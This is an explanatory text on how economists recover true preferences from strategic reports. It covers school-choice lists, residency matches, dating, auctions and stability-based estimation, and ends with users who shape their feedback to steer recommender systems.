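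Researchers can't observe real families' true preferences, so they look for indirect signs that families rank schools strategically. In Cambridge, children have priority at the two schools closest to home, and families can list up to three programmes. Agarwal and Somaini compared families living just on either side of the line where a child loses priority at a school. These families should like the school about equally, but those without priority were 5.75 percentage points less likely to list it first. At competitive schools, the drop was 7.27 points. At a false boundary, where priority did not change, the difference was 0.07 points.

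The drop at competitive schools was even larger, 11.07 points, among children who paid for their school lunches. The city assigns these children separately from those who get free or subsidised lunches, and they face more competition. Some families might have chosen their homes to get priority at a school they already liked, though the researchers found no sign of this in house prices. Using a model of how families choose their lists, the researchers estimated that 83 per cent of students got their stated first choice but only 72 per cent got their true first choice. A city that judged its schools by stated first choices would overestimate how satisfied families were.

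Families can respond to the rules only if they know them. In the year that Charlotte, North Carolina, redrew its neighbourhood boundaries, other researchers found no change in the average quality of the schools that families listed. Agarwal and Somaini point out that Charlotte had not made the details of its procedure clear, whereas Cambridge publishes them on its website.

Boston's 2004 school guide encouraged parents to shade their rankings, telling those who wanted a better chance at their first choice to "consider choosing less popular schools". Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, found that many parents had followed such advice. The Lyndon elementary school had 50 places, and 151 families ranked it first but only 45 ranked it second. Families who knew how popular it was would not waste their second choice on it. When the researchers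 asked officials whether every nearby family ranked the Lyndon first, the officials said of course not, because families couldn't get in without priority.

Other Boston families did not seem to know this. If more students rank a school first than it has places, it fills up in the first round, so ranking it second is pointless. Of 15,135 students, 2,910 still ranked schools like this both first and second, and 782 of them ended up without a place. At least 63 of the 782 would have got into a school on their list if they had left out their second choice. Some of the others may have planned to go to a private school if they were rejected. In 2005 the city voted to switch to deferred acceptance, partly because the old system gave an advantage to families who understood it.

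A learner studying Boston's old lists would therefore see both shaded and honest ones. If it took them all at face value, it would underestimate the demand for popular schools. If it assumed that every family was shading skilfully, it could overestimate how much an honest family valued its first choice. In the three-school example, an honest family that ranked a first might value it at 10, but the learner would infer a value of at least 20.

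### Misreporting when honesty is safe

People gain nothing by misreporting their preferences under a strategy-proof procedure, but some still do, and the rate varies between procedures. In *School choice under complete information*, Chen, Liang and Sönmez (2016) repeated the Michigan experiment with participants who had full information about the market. More participants were truthful under top trading cycles, which in effect lets students trade priorities, than under deferred acceptance, although both are strategy-proof.

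Even people who should understand a ranking procedure sometimes misreport their preferences against their own interest. Some of the clearest evidence comes from graduating American medical students, who submit ranked lists of hospital training programmes to a national clearinghouse that uses a version of deferred acceptance. In *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) recruited 1,714 of these students shortly after the deadline for their real lists. They asked each student to rank five imaginary programmes, explained that the same procedure would decide the results, and paid them with gift cards worth $50 for the best programme down to $7.50 for the worst. Every student had some chance at every programme, so leaving one out or changing the order could only reduce the expected payment. Even so, 23.3 per cent did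 one or both.

If these students cared only about the money, they made an error. Students who had taken advice from the clearinghouse's website were 12 percentage points more likely to submit the best list, which also suggests misunderstanding played a part. Those who misreported may have been following a rule of thumb that works under other procedures, such as ranking a programme highly if you are likely to get in. The researchers gave each student a random test score that affected her chances. In the second-lowest tenth of scores, 28.6 per cent of students misreported, compared with 14.0 per cent in the second-highest tenth.

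Outside the laboratory, many applicants leave out a school because they think they have no chance there, which Che and colleagues call skipping the impossible. Strategy-proofness guarantees that an honest list never hurts a student, but if she is sure a school will reject her, she loses nothing by leaving it off and may save some effort. Many outright mistakes are harmless for the same reason. In Hungary, 17 per cent of college applicants ranked a programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one, but correcting this would have changed the assignments of only 4 per cent of them.

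Skipping a school does hurt a student who underestimates her chances. Students in Mexico City submit their lists before they take the exam that decides their priority. Chen and Pereyra (2016), in *Self-Selection in School Choice*, studied students who said they most wanted one of the national university's elite high schools but ranked none of them first. About 23 per cent of these students scored high enough for at least one. Official guidance may have contributed to these choices, since it told applicants to be "very conscious and objective" about how they were likely to perform.

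After accounting for grades and other factors, students from low-income families were 8 percentage points more likely than those from high-income families not to rank their preferred elite schools first. The gap was 13 points among students with the weakest grades and almost disappeared among those with the best grades.

But students' reluctance to ask for these schools explains little of who gets in. When Chen and Pereyra corrected the lists of students who had wrongly ruled themselves out, the number of low-income students at the schools rose by 5.2 per cent. *Unpacking the Socioeconomic Status Gap in Exam-Based School Admissions* (2026) estimates that exam scores explain 83 per cent of the gap between richer and poorer students in assignment to the city's elite schools, and that preferences explain only 6 per cent.

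### Avoiding disappointment

Some students who don't list a school they are unlikely to get into may understand the procedure but want to avoid disappointment. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (Meisner and von Wangenheim, 2022) models students who compare the school they get with the schools they might have got, and feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A student who leaves a school off her list gives up her chance of getting in, but she also stops hoping for it.

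Suppose a student is certain of a place at her local school, worth 4 to her, and has a 10 per cent chance at a selective school worth 10. Listing the selective school first raises her expected value from 4 to 4.6. But nine times out of ten she will end up at the local school and feel the loss of a one-in-ten chance of something 6 points better. This expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1 × 6, or 0.54. Her expected feeling of gain, if she gets in when she might well not have, is also 0.54, so the two would cancel out if they mattered equally to her. If she puts extra weight Λ on losses, the net effect of these feelings is a loss of 0.54Λ. When Λ is more than about 1.11, this outweighs the 0.6 she gains by listing the selective school, and she is better off leaving it out.

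More generally, suppose the selective school is better by d and she has a probability p of getting in. Listing it gains her pd in expected value and costs her Λp(1 − p)d in expected disappointment. She leaves it out if

Λ > 1 / (1 − p)

The lower her chances, the less loss-averse she has to be to leave the school out. If Λ is 1.5, she will leave it out whenever her chance is below one in three. The difference in value, d, has canceled out of the formula, so a student who longs for the selective school and one who only slightly prefers it will give up on it at the same odds if they are equally loss-averse. In this simple case, we can't infer how much a student wants the school from her decision to leave it out.

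A student who leaves a school off her list to avoid disappointment gets a worse expected placement, but she may feel better overall. Whether this is strategic shading depends on whether disappointment counts as part of the result. If it does, deferred acceptance is no longer strategy-proof for her.

The model fits the finding that people with poor chances misreport most, though confusion could explain that too. Rees-Jones and Skowronek tried to test the role of expectations by asking a random half of their medical students where they expected to be placed and reminding them of it as they made their lists. This made no difference, which is fairly weak evidence against the model, since a reminder may not change how much a rejection hurts, and few people will be very upset about missing out on a gift card. Meisner and von Wangenheim think that both confusion and loss aversion play a part. They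 discuss an experiment in which most mistakes disappeared when participants took turns choosing from whatever was left. That result fits both explanations, because taking turns makes the rules easier to understand and also removes the risk of rejection.

### Dating and other markets without a clearinghouse

People looking for a partner approach each other directly instead of submitting a ranked list to a central office. Asking takes time and may end in rejection. If k measures these drawbacks, approaching someone is worthwhile only when the chance of success multiplied by the value of success is greater than k. Suppose one person on a dating site is worth 10 to a user and has a 5 per cent chance of replying, while another is worth 6 and has a 40 per cent chance. The expected values are 0.5 and 2.4. If k is 0.6, the user will write only to the second person, and a learner would wrongly conclude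 that he prefers her. If k is 0.1, he will write to both.

Sending a message on a dating site takes little effort, and fear of rejection seems to have little effect on whom users write to. In *Matching and Sorting in Online Dating*, Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010) studied users of an American site in Boston and San Diego. Their data showed which profiles each user opened and whether the user then sent a message, and they had other people rate the photographs for attractiveness. Users were more likely to write to more attractive people, however attractive they were themselves. A strong fear of rejection would have led less attractive users to avoid the most attractive profiles, so the researchers treated first messages as a reasonable guide to preferences. Their test shows that this fear was not strong enough to reverse users' order of preference, but it could still have made them somewhat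 less likely to write to the most attractive people.

Bruch and Newman (2018), in *Aspirational Pursuit of Mates in Online Dating Markets*, also found that people aim high. They ranked heterosexual users in New York, Boston, Chicago and Seattle by how many messages they received and how desirable the senders were. On average, both men and women pursued people about 25 per cent more desirable than themselves. Users also wrote longer messages to more desirable people, so the odds may affect how much effort people put into asking as well as whom they ask. The ranking is based on messages, so it would understate how desirable the most popular users were if many people had been too discouraged to write to them.

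Speed daters have even less to lose by asking. In *Dating Preferences and Meeting Opportunities in Mate Choice Decisions*, Belot and Francesconi (2013) used records from a British agency whose customers met a series of people for a few minutes each and later told the agency whom they would like to see again. Customers could name as many people as they liked, and the agency passed on contact details only if both people said yes, so nobody had to face rejection in person. Customers therefore had little reason to misstate whom they wanted to see again.

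Their choices still depended heavily on who else had come. People did not know in advance whom they would meet, so the researchers could compare similar customers who happened to attend different events. They found some clear preferences, including for people of similar age and education. But in a 2006 working paper on the same agency, they attributed almost all of the variation in the occupation, height and smoking habits of the people chosen to who attended the event. Preferences mattered more for age, though still less than opportunity. If a woman says yes to two smokers at an event full of smokers, a learner should not conclude that she likes smoking, even if she chose honestly.

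Universities and employers also have to consider who is likely to accept their offers. *Learning Strategies in Decentralized Matching Markets under Uncertain Preferences* (Dai and Jordan, 2020) models colleges that make offers without knowing which students will accept. Each college judges applicants by a score that all colleges use, such as an exam result, and by how well they fit that college. It then uses previous students' answers to estimate each applicant's chance of accepting, which depends on competing offers and on how popular the college is that year. If it makes too few offers, it will have empty places, and if it makes too many, it may have more students than it can teach.

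A college that could make only one offer would have a strong reason to pass over its favourite applicant if that applicant was unlikely to accept. If it valued one applicant at 10 and another at 7, and their chances of accepting were 20 and 60 per cent, the expected values of the two offers would be 2 and 4.2. A college that can make many offers has less reason to do this, since it can make extra offers to allow for refusals. Dai and Jordan prove that, in the limit, their method makes it safe for colleges to act straightforwardly on their preferences.

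When each college has to consider what the others will do, its offers can be misleading even if every applicant would be happy to accept. Che and colleagues describe a model with two colleges, each with one place, and two students, each equally likely to prefer either college. Suppose both colleges value the first student at 3 and the second at 2. If both offer a place to the first student, each has an even chance of getting her, for an expected value of 1.5. Either college would do better to switch its offer to the second student and be sure of 2. A learner seeing this offer would conclude that the college preferred the second student.

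The schools may also choose whom to pursue by chance, for instance by using an irrelevant detail of the applications. They would then appear to value that detail, even though they do not care about it.

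## Working back from strategic reports to wants

People who misstate what they want usually have a reason, and a learner can correct for it if the reason is known. It has to find the wants that would have made a person's request her best option, given the rules and what she expected other people to do. Economists have several methods for this. Methods that assume more about how people choose tend to give more precise answers, but those answers can be badly wrong if people don't choose that way.

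### Auctions

In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. A bidder would gain nothing by winning if she bid the object's full value to her, so she bids less. How much less depends on what she thinks her rivals will bid.

Suppose n people take part, and each knows what the object is worth to her but not what it is worth to the others. Let G(b) be the probability that any one rival bids less than b, and let g(b) be the rate at which G rises as b rises. A bidder who values the object at v and bids b beats all her rivals with probability G(b)^(n−1), so her expected profit is

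(v − b) × G(b)^(n−1)

Raising her bid a little makes her more likely to win but reduces her profit if she does. At her best bid the two effects cancel out, which gives

v = b + G(b) / ((n − 1)g(b))

The fraction is the amount by which she shaded her bid. The economists Emmanuel Guerre, Isabelle Perrigne and Quang Vuong showed in 2000 how to use this formula on real auctions. A researcher can calculate the fraction without knowing the bidders' values, because bidders shade in response to one another's bids, and G and g can be estimated from the bids in enough auctions.

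Suppose two bidders each have a value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If both do the best they can against each other, each bids half her value. Bids then fall evenly between 0 and 0.5, so G(b) is 2b and g(b) is 2. A bid of 0.3 implies a value of 0.3 + 0.6 / 2, or 0.6. A learner that assumed the bid equaled the bidder's value would estimate 0.3, half the correct figure.

The formula assumes that bidders know how their rivals tend to bid and that they care only about expected profit. If one confused bidder offered her full value of 0.3, the formula would still give a value of 0.6. It would also overestimate the value of someone who hated losing, because she would bid more than someone who cared only about profit. The researcher also has to know the situation. If he believed there were three bidders when there were two, he would infer a value of 0.45 from the same bid.

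It is harder to infer values from school lists than from bids. A bid is one number, and so is the value behind it. A list depends on how much the applicant values every school, and there are far fewer possible lists than combinations of values, so each list fits many combinations.

### Lists as choices among lotteries

Agarwal and Somaini adapted the auction method to school choice. Che and colleagues, in their 2025 survey of the field, call theirs the dominant approach for procedures that reward shading. It treats each list as a lottery ticket that gives the applicant some chance of a place at each school. Let u stand for her values for all the schools, and L(R) for her chances at each of them if she submits list R. Multiplying each value by its chance and adding up the results gives the list's expected value, written u · L(R). If she submitted R because it was her best list, then

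u · L(R) ≥ u · L(R′) for every other list R′ she could have submitted

Take the earlier applicant who listed school b first, for a 0.9 chance of a place, instead of a, for a 0.3 chance, with c as a certain fallback. We could put an upper limit on what a was worth to her only because we knew what b and c were worth. A researcher would not know this. Comparing her list with the truthful one then shows only that 0.9b + 0.1c ≥ 0.3a + 0.7c, which simplifies to

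a − c ≤ 3(b − c)

In other words, a's advantage over c is at most three times b's advantage over c. Any values that satisfy this condition would explain her choice between the two lists.

Researchers can learn more by watching how applicants' lists change when the chances of admission change. Suppose school a adds a class the next year, which raises the chance of getting in from 0.3 to 0.45 and changes nothing else. Applicants will now list b first only if a's advantage is at most twice b's. If the share listing a first rises from 20 to 35 per cent, then for about 15 per cent of applicants, a's advantage must be between two and three times b's. This assumes that applicants in the two years have the same tastes.

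School records rarely contain many changes like this, so Agarwal and Somaini also relied on distance. Families should want a school less the further away it is, and the distance at which they stop asking for it indicates how much they like everything else about it. The researchers could therefore measure a school's value in miles. These measurements would be misleading if families had moved to be near a school they especially liked, for reasons that did not appear in the data.

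They estimated tastes in two steps. First, they worked out applicants' chances of admission. They drew random groups of applicants from the real records, gave them new lottery numbers, ran the city's assignment procedure and noted how hard each school was to get into. After 1,000 runs, they could calculate an applicant's chances under any of the 1,885 lists she might have submitted, including lists nobody chose. Then they looked for the tastes that would best explain the real lists, given those chances.

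The first step produces accurate chances of admission, but families may have believed their chances were different. The researchers therefore compared estimates under several assumptions about what families believed. The table shows the results for Graham & Parks, one of the most popular schools in Cambridge. Each figure is the average value families placed on the school, in miles, compared with the average school in the city.

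| What the researchers assumed | Children who pay for lunch | Children with free or subsidised lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone lists schools honestly | 1.29 | 0.40 |
| Families know their true chances | 1.93 | −0.20 |
| Families expect last year's chances | 1.89 | −0.19 |
| Families ignore their own priority and lunch status | 1.85 | 0.47 |
| Some families list honestly and others know their chances | 1.53 | 0.52 |

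In each of the five years studied, Graham & Parks turned away every child who paid for lunch and had no priority there, even those who had ranked it first. Many families in this group therefore had good reason not to ask for it. When the researchers allowed for this, their estimate of the school's value to these families rose by about half, with little difference between the three sets of beliefs they assumed.

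Beliefs mattered much more for poorer families. In a typical year the school did not reject any child with a free or subsidised lunch. If these families knew that, then the low number who applied suggests they didn't much like the school. But if they thought getting in was as hard for them as for everyone else, some who liked it may not have applied. The estimates are imprecise (the −0.20 has a standard error of 0.33), so the true figure could well be positive. A city would want to know whether these families disliked its most popular school or just didn't realise they could get in, but it can't tell from their lists.

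The method can also give misleading results when families choose carelessly. When Agarwal and Somaini assumed that families listed schools honestly, they estimated that about half of students preferred at least five of the city's schools to being left without a place. When they assumed that families were strategic, about half preferred at most two. Many families had used their second or third line on a school almost certain to reject them. A strategic family would do this only if it disliked the schools it could have named instead, so the model ranked those schools below having no place at all. But a family that had not thought much about its lower choices would look the same in the data. Having no place was also less serious than it sounds, since 92 per cent of children left without one later got into a school in the system.

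The researchers found that 97.3 per cent of the lists could have been the best choice for someone who knew the true chances of admission. This is weak support for the model, because they also showed that nearly any list is the best choice for someone with suitable tastes. It is therefore hard to tell an honest family from a strategic one with unusual preferences. The researchers estimated that about a third of families listed schools honestly even when it hurt them, but they had to assume that honest and strategic families had the same tastes. In Barcelona, other economists estimated that more than 94 per cent of families were strategic.

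Even with only ten schools and no limit on length, an applicant can submit about 9.9 million different lists, too many to compare one by one. If her chances at different schools are independent and each extra application costs the same, researchers can find her best set of schools by repeatedly adding the one that would raise her expected value most. This method fails when schools rely on the same exam or lottery. Suppose two schools would each accept her with probability 0.5. If their decisions are independent, applying to both gives her a 75 per cent chance of at least one place. If both schools use the same lottery number and cutoff, applying to the second leaves her chance at 50 per cent.

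Other researchers assume that applicants themselves take shortcuts, such as filling in each line as if it were the last. Che and colleagues caution that such an assumption may fit one city but not another.

### Asking people what they expect

Researchers can ask families what they believe instead of guessing. Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2020) did this in New Haven, whose procedure resembles immediate acceptance. According to Che and colleagues, the study combined a survey of families' preferences and expected chances with records of where they applied and enrolled. The researchers then replaced L with the families' expectations and looked for the tastes that would make each list the best one given those expectations.

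As the previous section described, New Haven families were often wrong about their chances of admission. If a family leaves out a school because it wrongly thinks it can't get in, a researcher who assumes the family knows its true chances will conclude that it dislikes the school. Asking the family what it believes its chances are would prevent this mistake.

The method still assumes that families make the best choice given what they believe. If a parent knows her chances but makes a mistake on the form, the method attributes her list to tastes she doesn't have. It also relies on people to say how likely they are to get in, which is hard for someone who has never thought about admissions in percentages. Most cities have no such survey to go with their records.

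### Treating the assignment as a choice

When schools rank applicants by a score that applicants know in advance, researchers may not need to work out what applicants believed about their chances of admission. In *Beyond Truth-Telling*, Fack, Grenet and He (2019) ignore the lists students submitted and look at where each student ended up and which other schools would have admitted that student.

A school's cutoff is the lowest score among the students it admitted, or zero if it had places left over. A student's feasible schools are those whose cutoffs she met. The method assumes stability, meaning that every student got a place at her favourite feasible school. Che and colleagues give an example with four schools, whose cutoffs are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If a student with a score of 0.7 goes to the school with the cutoff of 0.4, she must prefer it to the ones with cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.6.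 We can't tell from her assignment how she ranks the school with the cutoff of 0.8, because it would have rejected her.

Researchers can then apply the usual choice rule, with the student's feasible schools as the choice set C. They estimate each school's utility from measurable factors, such as its distance from her home, plus an average value for the school itself. Limiting C in this way addresses choice set misspecification, because the researchers no longer assume that every student could have attended every school. They need the scores, the assignments and the number of places, but not the students' lists.

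Stability can hold even when many lists are not honest. If a student leaves out a school that would have rejected her anyway, she is still assigned to the same school. Fack and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the share of students who miss out on their favourite feasible school shrinks towards zero as the numbers of students and places grow. In a large system cutoffs are easier to predict, so students are less likely to leave out a school that would have taken them. Artemov, Che and He later extended this result to students who make mistakes, provided the mistakes do them little harm.

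### A test with known preferences

Fack and colleagues compared this approach with one that treats students' lists as truthful. The second approach usually assumes weak truth-telling, which means that a student ranks the schools she names in her true order and prefers all of them to any school she leaves out.

The researchers simulated 500 sets of applications, each with 500 students and six schools, under deferred acceptance. Students could name up to four schools and chose their lists strategically. Only 39 per cent of students met the weak truth-telling assumption, but almost all got into their favourite feasible school. The table gives the average estimates, with School 1 fixed at zero.

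| School | Places | True value | Estimate assuming truth-telling | Estimate assuming stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.50 | −0.13 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 25 | 1.00 | −2.08 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 50 | 1.50 | −1.29 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 150 | 2.00 | 0.56 | 2.02 |
| 6 | 150 | 2.50 | 0.23 | 2.53 |

The estimates that assumed truth-telling ranked School 3 last, although students liked it better than Schools 1 and 2. School 3 had few places and therefore a high cutoff, so many students left it off their lists, and the method treated each omission as a sign of dislike. The 95 per cent confidence intervals from this method, which should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, never did so for any of these schools. The estimates that assumed stability were about right on average, but for School 3 they varied much more from one simulation to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.58 compared with 0.14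 for the truth-telling estimates. A researcher who assumed stability and had data from only one city could therefore get an inaccurate estimate.

Assuming truth-telling also exaggerated how much more stronger students cared about school quality than weaker students did. The true size of this effect in the simulation was 3.00. The estimate was 9.40 under truth-telling and 2.97 under stability, although the stability estimates again varied widely. Weaker students had left out good schools that they expected to reject them, so taking their lists at face value made them seem to care much less about quality than they did.

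In another version, students could list all six schools but lost a millionth of a unit of utility for each one after the first. This stopped about a fifth of them from meeting the truth-telling assumption, and the estimate for School 3 fell to 0.57. Even a loss this small can outweigh the benefit to students of listing a school that is nearly certain to reject them.

The simulated students' tastes followed the same type of formula that the stability method uses, which gave the method an advantage. The simulations therefore don't show how well it works when real tastes follow a different pattern.

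### High schools in Paris

Fack and colleagues then studied 1,590 students who applied to the 11 public high schools in the south of Paris in 2013. Students could list up to eight schools. The city ranked students by grades and gave low-income students a bonus large enough to put them ahead of everyone else in the district. Admission cutoffs had changed little since the previous year, so students had some idea of where they could get in.

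Among students without the bonus, nearly all who scored above the cutoff of a highly selective school listed it. Below the cutoff, the share who listed it fell quickly as scores fell. If students with lower grades simply liked selective schools less, we would expect the share to decline gradually, not to start falling at the cutoff. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for scores in a national exam that played no part in admissions.

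The two methods disagreed most about popular or small schools that many students had left off their lists. One school had 91 places, and 61 per cent of students did not list it. A typical student would travel an estimated 1.59 kilometres farther to attend it than to attend the reference school under truth-telling, and 4.46 kilometres farther under stability. For the most selective school, the estimate rose from 5.35 kilometres under truth-telling to 7.28 under stability. But it fell to 5.61 when the researchers combined stability with information from the lists, so it is less clear how much truth-telling had understated that school's appeal.

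The researchers used a Hausman test to choose between the assumptions. If students had listed schools truthfully, both methods should have given similar results, apart from random error. The differences were too large for that, so the researchers rejected truth-telling. They also tested whether any set of tastes could fit both the assignments and the order of the schools on students' lists, and found no significant conflict with stability.

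The stability estimates also made better predictions. On average, they gave a 38 per cent chance to the school each student attended, compared with 22 per cent for the truth-telling estimates. This comparison favours stability somewhat, because that method already used the assignments. Stability also did better at predicting which of a student's top two schools she had put first. This is more impressive, because more than half of students had at least one school in their top two that was out of reach, and their assignments gave no information about how much they liked it. Even so, the average probability it gave to the correct order was only 62 per cent, against 55 per cent for truth-telling and 50 per cent for a coin toss.

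Fack and colleagues warn that these tests don't prove that students were hiding their preferences. The tests assume that the formula for students' tastes is correct. If it is wrong, the two methods could give different results even when every list was honest.

### When a school was open but the student did not know

Under stability, a school counts as an option for any student who met its cutoff, whether or not she knew she would. In Mexico City, some students ruled out the elite schools before the exam because they expected to be rejected, then scored high enough for one. A researcher who assumed stability would again misspecify the choice set, and would mistake this expectation for a preference for the schools where the students ended up.

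Uncertainty can also help, because it gives students a reason to be careful. Che and colleagues describe a newer method that uses this. Suppose one lottery decides admission to schools a, b and c under deferred acceptance, and a always has the highest cutoff and c the lowest. A student lists b, then c, and leaves out a. Depending on her lottery number, all three schools could be open to her, or only b and c, or only c. If she preferred a to b, leaving out a would get her a worse place whenever all three were open. If she preferred c to b, listing b first would get her a worse place whenever both were open. We can therefore infer that b is her favourite. We can't tell whether she prefers a or c, because b is open whenever a is, so she would never have to choose between a and c.

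Estimating tastes in this way is most useful for predicting what people would do with different options. Artemov, Che and He simulated changes to admission rules and predicted where students would go. Predictions that reused the old lists were wrong for 40 per cent of students. When the researchers instead estimated tastes from stability and assumed that students would rank schools honestly under the new rules, their predictions were wrong for fewer than 5 per cent. The old lists could not show that students who had left out a school because it was closed to them would ask for it once it opened.

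### Settling for a range

In some systems, researchers can't plausibly assume either truth-telling or stability. If a lottery decides admission and students can name only three schools out of hundreds, they have to leave out many they like, and some will miss a school that would have taken them. Researchers can then make the weaker assumption that nobody uses a dominated strategy. A list is dominated if another list would never give a worse result and would sometimes give a better one.

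Under deferred acceptance, listing schools out of order is dominated even when students can name only a few. If a student prefers North to South but lists South first, swapping them can only help. The order of the schools she names is therefore genuine, but leaving a school out reveals nothing. This puts limits on how many students prefer North:

share listing North above South ≤ share preferring North ≤ 1 − share listing South above North

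Suppose that 40 per cent of students list North above South, 25 per cent list South above North, and the other 35 per cent leave out at least one of them. Then between 40 and 75 per cent of students must prefer North to South. If the first two figures were 10 and 5 per cent, because most students had no room to list both, the range would be 10 to 95 per cent and we would learn almost nothing.

In Paris, Fack and colleagues found that this approach alone gave ranges too wide to be of much use, so they combined it with stability. Students' lists can also reveal preferences that their assignments don't. If every student lists both North and South, the lists show which school each student prefers, including students who could not have gotten into one of them.

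Even the weak assumption that people avoid dominated strategies can fail when the final assignment is still stable. A student who is sure that a school will reject her loses nothing by ranking it in the wrong place, so she may rank it carelessly. Taken literally, the lists of the Hungarian applicants who misplaced scholarships would suggest that they preferred not to receive the money. But few of those mistakes changed anyone's assignment, so they would have had little effect on a method that used only assignments.

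Economists have found similar ways to infer preferences under immediate acceptance with weaker assumptions about families. Che and colleagues describe research in Seoul that assumed families knew which schools were more competitive, but not their exact chances. Ranking a competitive school above an easier one is risky, so a family that does this must prefer the competitive school. A family that ranks the easier school first may prefer it or may be playing safe, so the researchers infer nothing from that choice. In Beijing, a model that allowed parents to be overly cautious explained their lists much better than one in which every parent chose the best possible list.

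### Choosing between assumptions

Studies of deferred acceptance increasingly assume stability, and Che and colleagues list examples from Brazil, Denmark, Ghana, Turkey and elsewhere. But the best assumption can differ from place to place. Kamada, Kojima and Matsushita (*The Walras-Bowley Lecture*, 2025) studied applications to public daycare in Japan, where families in one part of Tokyo could list only five daycares. They combined four assumptions about how families make their lists with four formulas for what families like, and compared the sixteen resulting models.

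The best-fitting of the sixteen models assumed that families guess optimistically at each daycare's cutoff, leave out daycares they could not get into even at that cutoff, and list the rest honestly. The researchers had added this assumption themselves. It fits the evidence from Paris that people skip options they think are closed to them, but the model may still be wrong about many families.

### Wants on the day of applying

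When these methods work, they recover what people wanted at the time they applied, which may differ from what they wanted earlier. The bonus for low-income students in Paris put them well above every cutoff in the district, so all 11 schools were open to them. If one of these students understood this and still chose a less selective school, Fack and colleagues would infer that she preferred it, and they would probably be right. But she might have wanted a selective school when she was younger and given up on it before she heard about the bonus. The estimate would be the same as if she had never wanted one.

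Most of these models assume that applicants know what they want and that it stays the same. Che and colleagues report that a growing number of studies now let preferences change as applicants learn more about their options. With records of more than one application, researchers can see whether a student's ranking has changed, but they would still need to find out why. If she dropped a school from her list, she may have visited it and disliked it, or she may have stopped wanting it after it rejected her. If she gave up on the school at 12 and first applied anywhere at 14, the records would not show the change.

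## When people shape their feedback to steer an AI system

School applicants misreport their preferences to get a better result in one round of assignments. Users of a system that learns from them can have a reason to misreport theirs even when nobody is competing with them, because each click or rating is also training data. It affects what the system will show them later, and sometimes what it will show everyone else.

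### Naive and strategic users

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models a user and a platform as players in a repeated game. The platform makes a recommendation, the user responds, and the platform updates its estimate of her tastes before making the next one. A naive user gives whatever response suits her best at that moment. A strategic user also considers how her response will affect later recommendations.

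Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, use a simpler version of this model. Let U(Z, B) be what the user gains from responding to recommendation Z with behaviour B, and let T be the number of recommendations she expects. The two kinds of user then choose as follows:

- naive: at each step t, the B that maximises U(Z_t, B)
- strategic: the way of responding that maximises the expected value of U(Z_1, B_1) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

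Suppose a user values watching a cat video at 2. She believes that if she watches it, her next ten recommendations will all be cat videos, worth 0.5 each because she will tire of them. If she skips it, she expects ten varied videos worth 1 each. Watching gives her 2 + 5 = 7 and skipping gives her 10, so she skips. A learner that treated her as a naive user would infer that she doesn't like the video, but her choice shows only that she values it at less than 5.

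This choice depends on her beliefs about the algorithm, even if they are wrong. A naive user would behave the same way whatever she believed about the algorithm, and whether or not she expected further recommendations. Researchers can therefore look for strategic behaviour by changing those beliefs and holding everything else fixed.

### The music-player experiment

In the 2024 paper, Cen and colleagues report doing this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each participant had two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose songs at random throughout, so the recommendations could not explain any difference between groups.

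The researchers told half the participants that they would get personalised recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what music people in general like. Before the first session, they asked everyone to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before the second, they repeated this request to one group, told another that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and told a third that it would give more weight to listening time.

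The group that heard about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, about 1.8 times the 6.4 rated by the group that heard about listening time (the paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9). The group that heard neither message fell roughly halfway between the two. Participants who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds and clicked the player's other controls 6.9 more times. They also spent less time on each song, which suggests that some gave up a little enjoyment to provide more feedback.

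Cen and colleagues argue that experimenter demand, in which participants do what they think the researchers want, cannot be the main explanation. Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, and neither description suggested how to behave. People who expected recommendations used the player's other controls more, even though the instructions never mentioned those controls. The group told about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes, although its instructions did not mention either. Participants under 35 responded mainly by skipping more songs, while older participants responded mainly by giving more ratings and using the other controls more.

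These arguments are stronger for the promise of recommendations than for the messages about the algorithm, because telling people that likes matter comes close to asking for likes. If people rated songs only to improve their recommendations, telling them that likes matter should also have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations. The researchers found no clear sign of this. They suggest that people bring habits from services they already use, which is plausible but hard to check with these data.

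The results also don't show that anyone gave false feedback. Someone who clicks "like" on more songs because she thinks likes matter may be reporting her tastes more fully. The survey after the experiment gives better evidence of false feedback. One participant hated a song by the band Blink-182 but clicked "like" anyway, hoping to hear more punk. Others said they avoided songs they enjoyed, browsed privately or kept several accounts.

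The researchers used ChatGPT to classify the survey answers. It classified 47 per cent of participants as definitely acting strategically on their own platforms, 28 per cent as not doing so and 25 per cent as unclear. The 47 per cent is a rough estimate because the question gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted people to report it, and because the classifications varied across ten runs, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

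### How common is it?

Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) write in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that strategic behaviour by users, "if existent at all, is likely to be relatively limited". But they define this narrowly, excluding some attempts to steer the system. In one example, a listener picks a track she doesn't especially want because she thinks it will bring her more music by the same artist. They count this as ordinary planning if she takes the system's behaviour as given or thinks the system is trying to help her. They would call it strategic if she were trying to stop a system from promoting content against her interests.

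Boutilier and colleagues are probably right that few users work out how everyone's behaviour and the system's responses fit together. However, the narrower definition hardly helps with reward inference, because the listener's choice gives a misleading picture of how much she likes that track whether or not it fits the definition.

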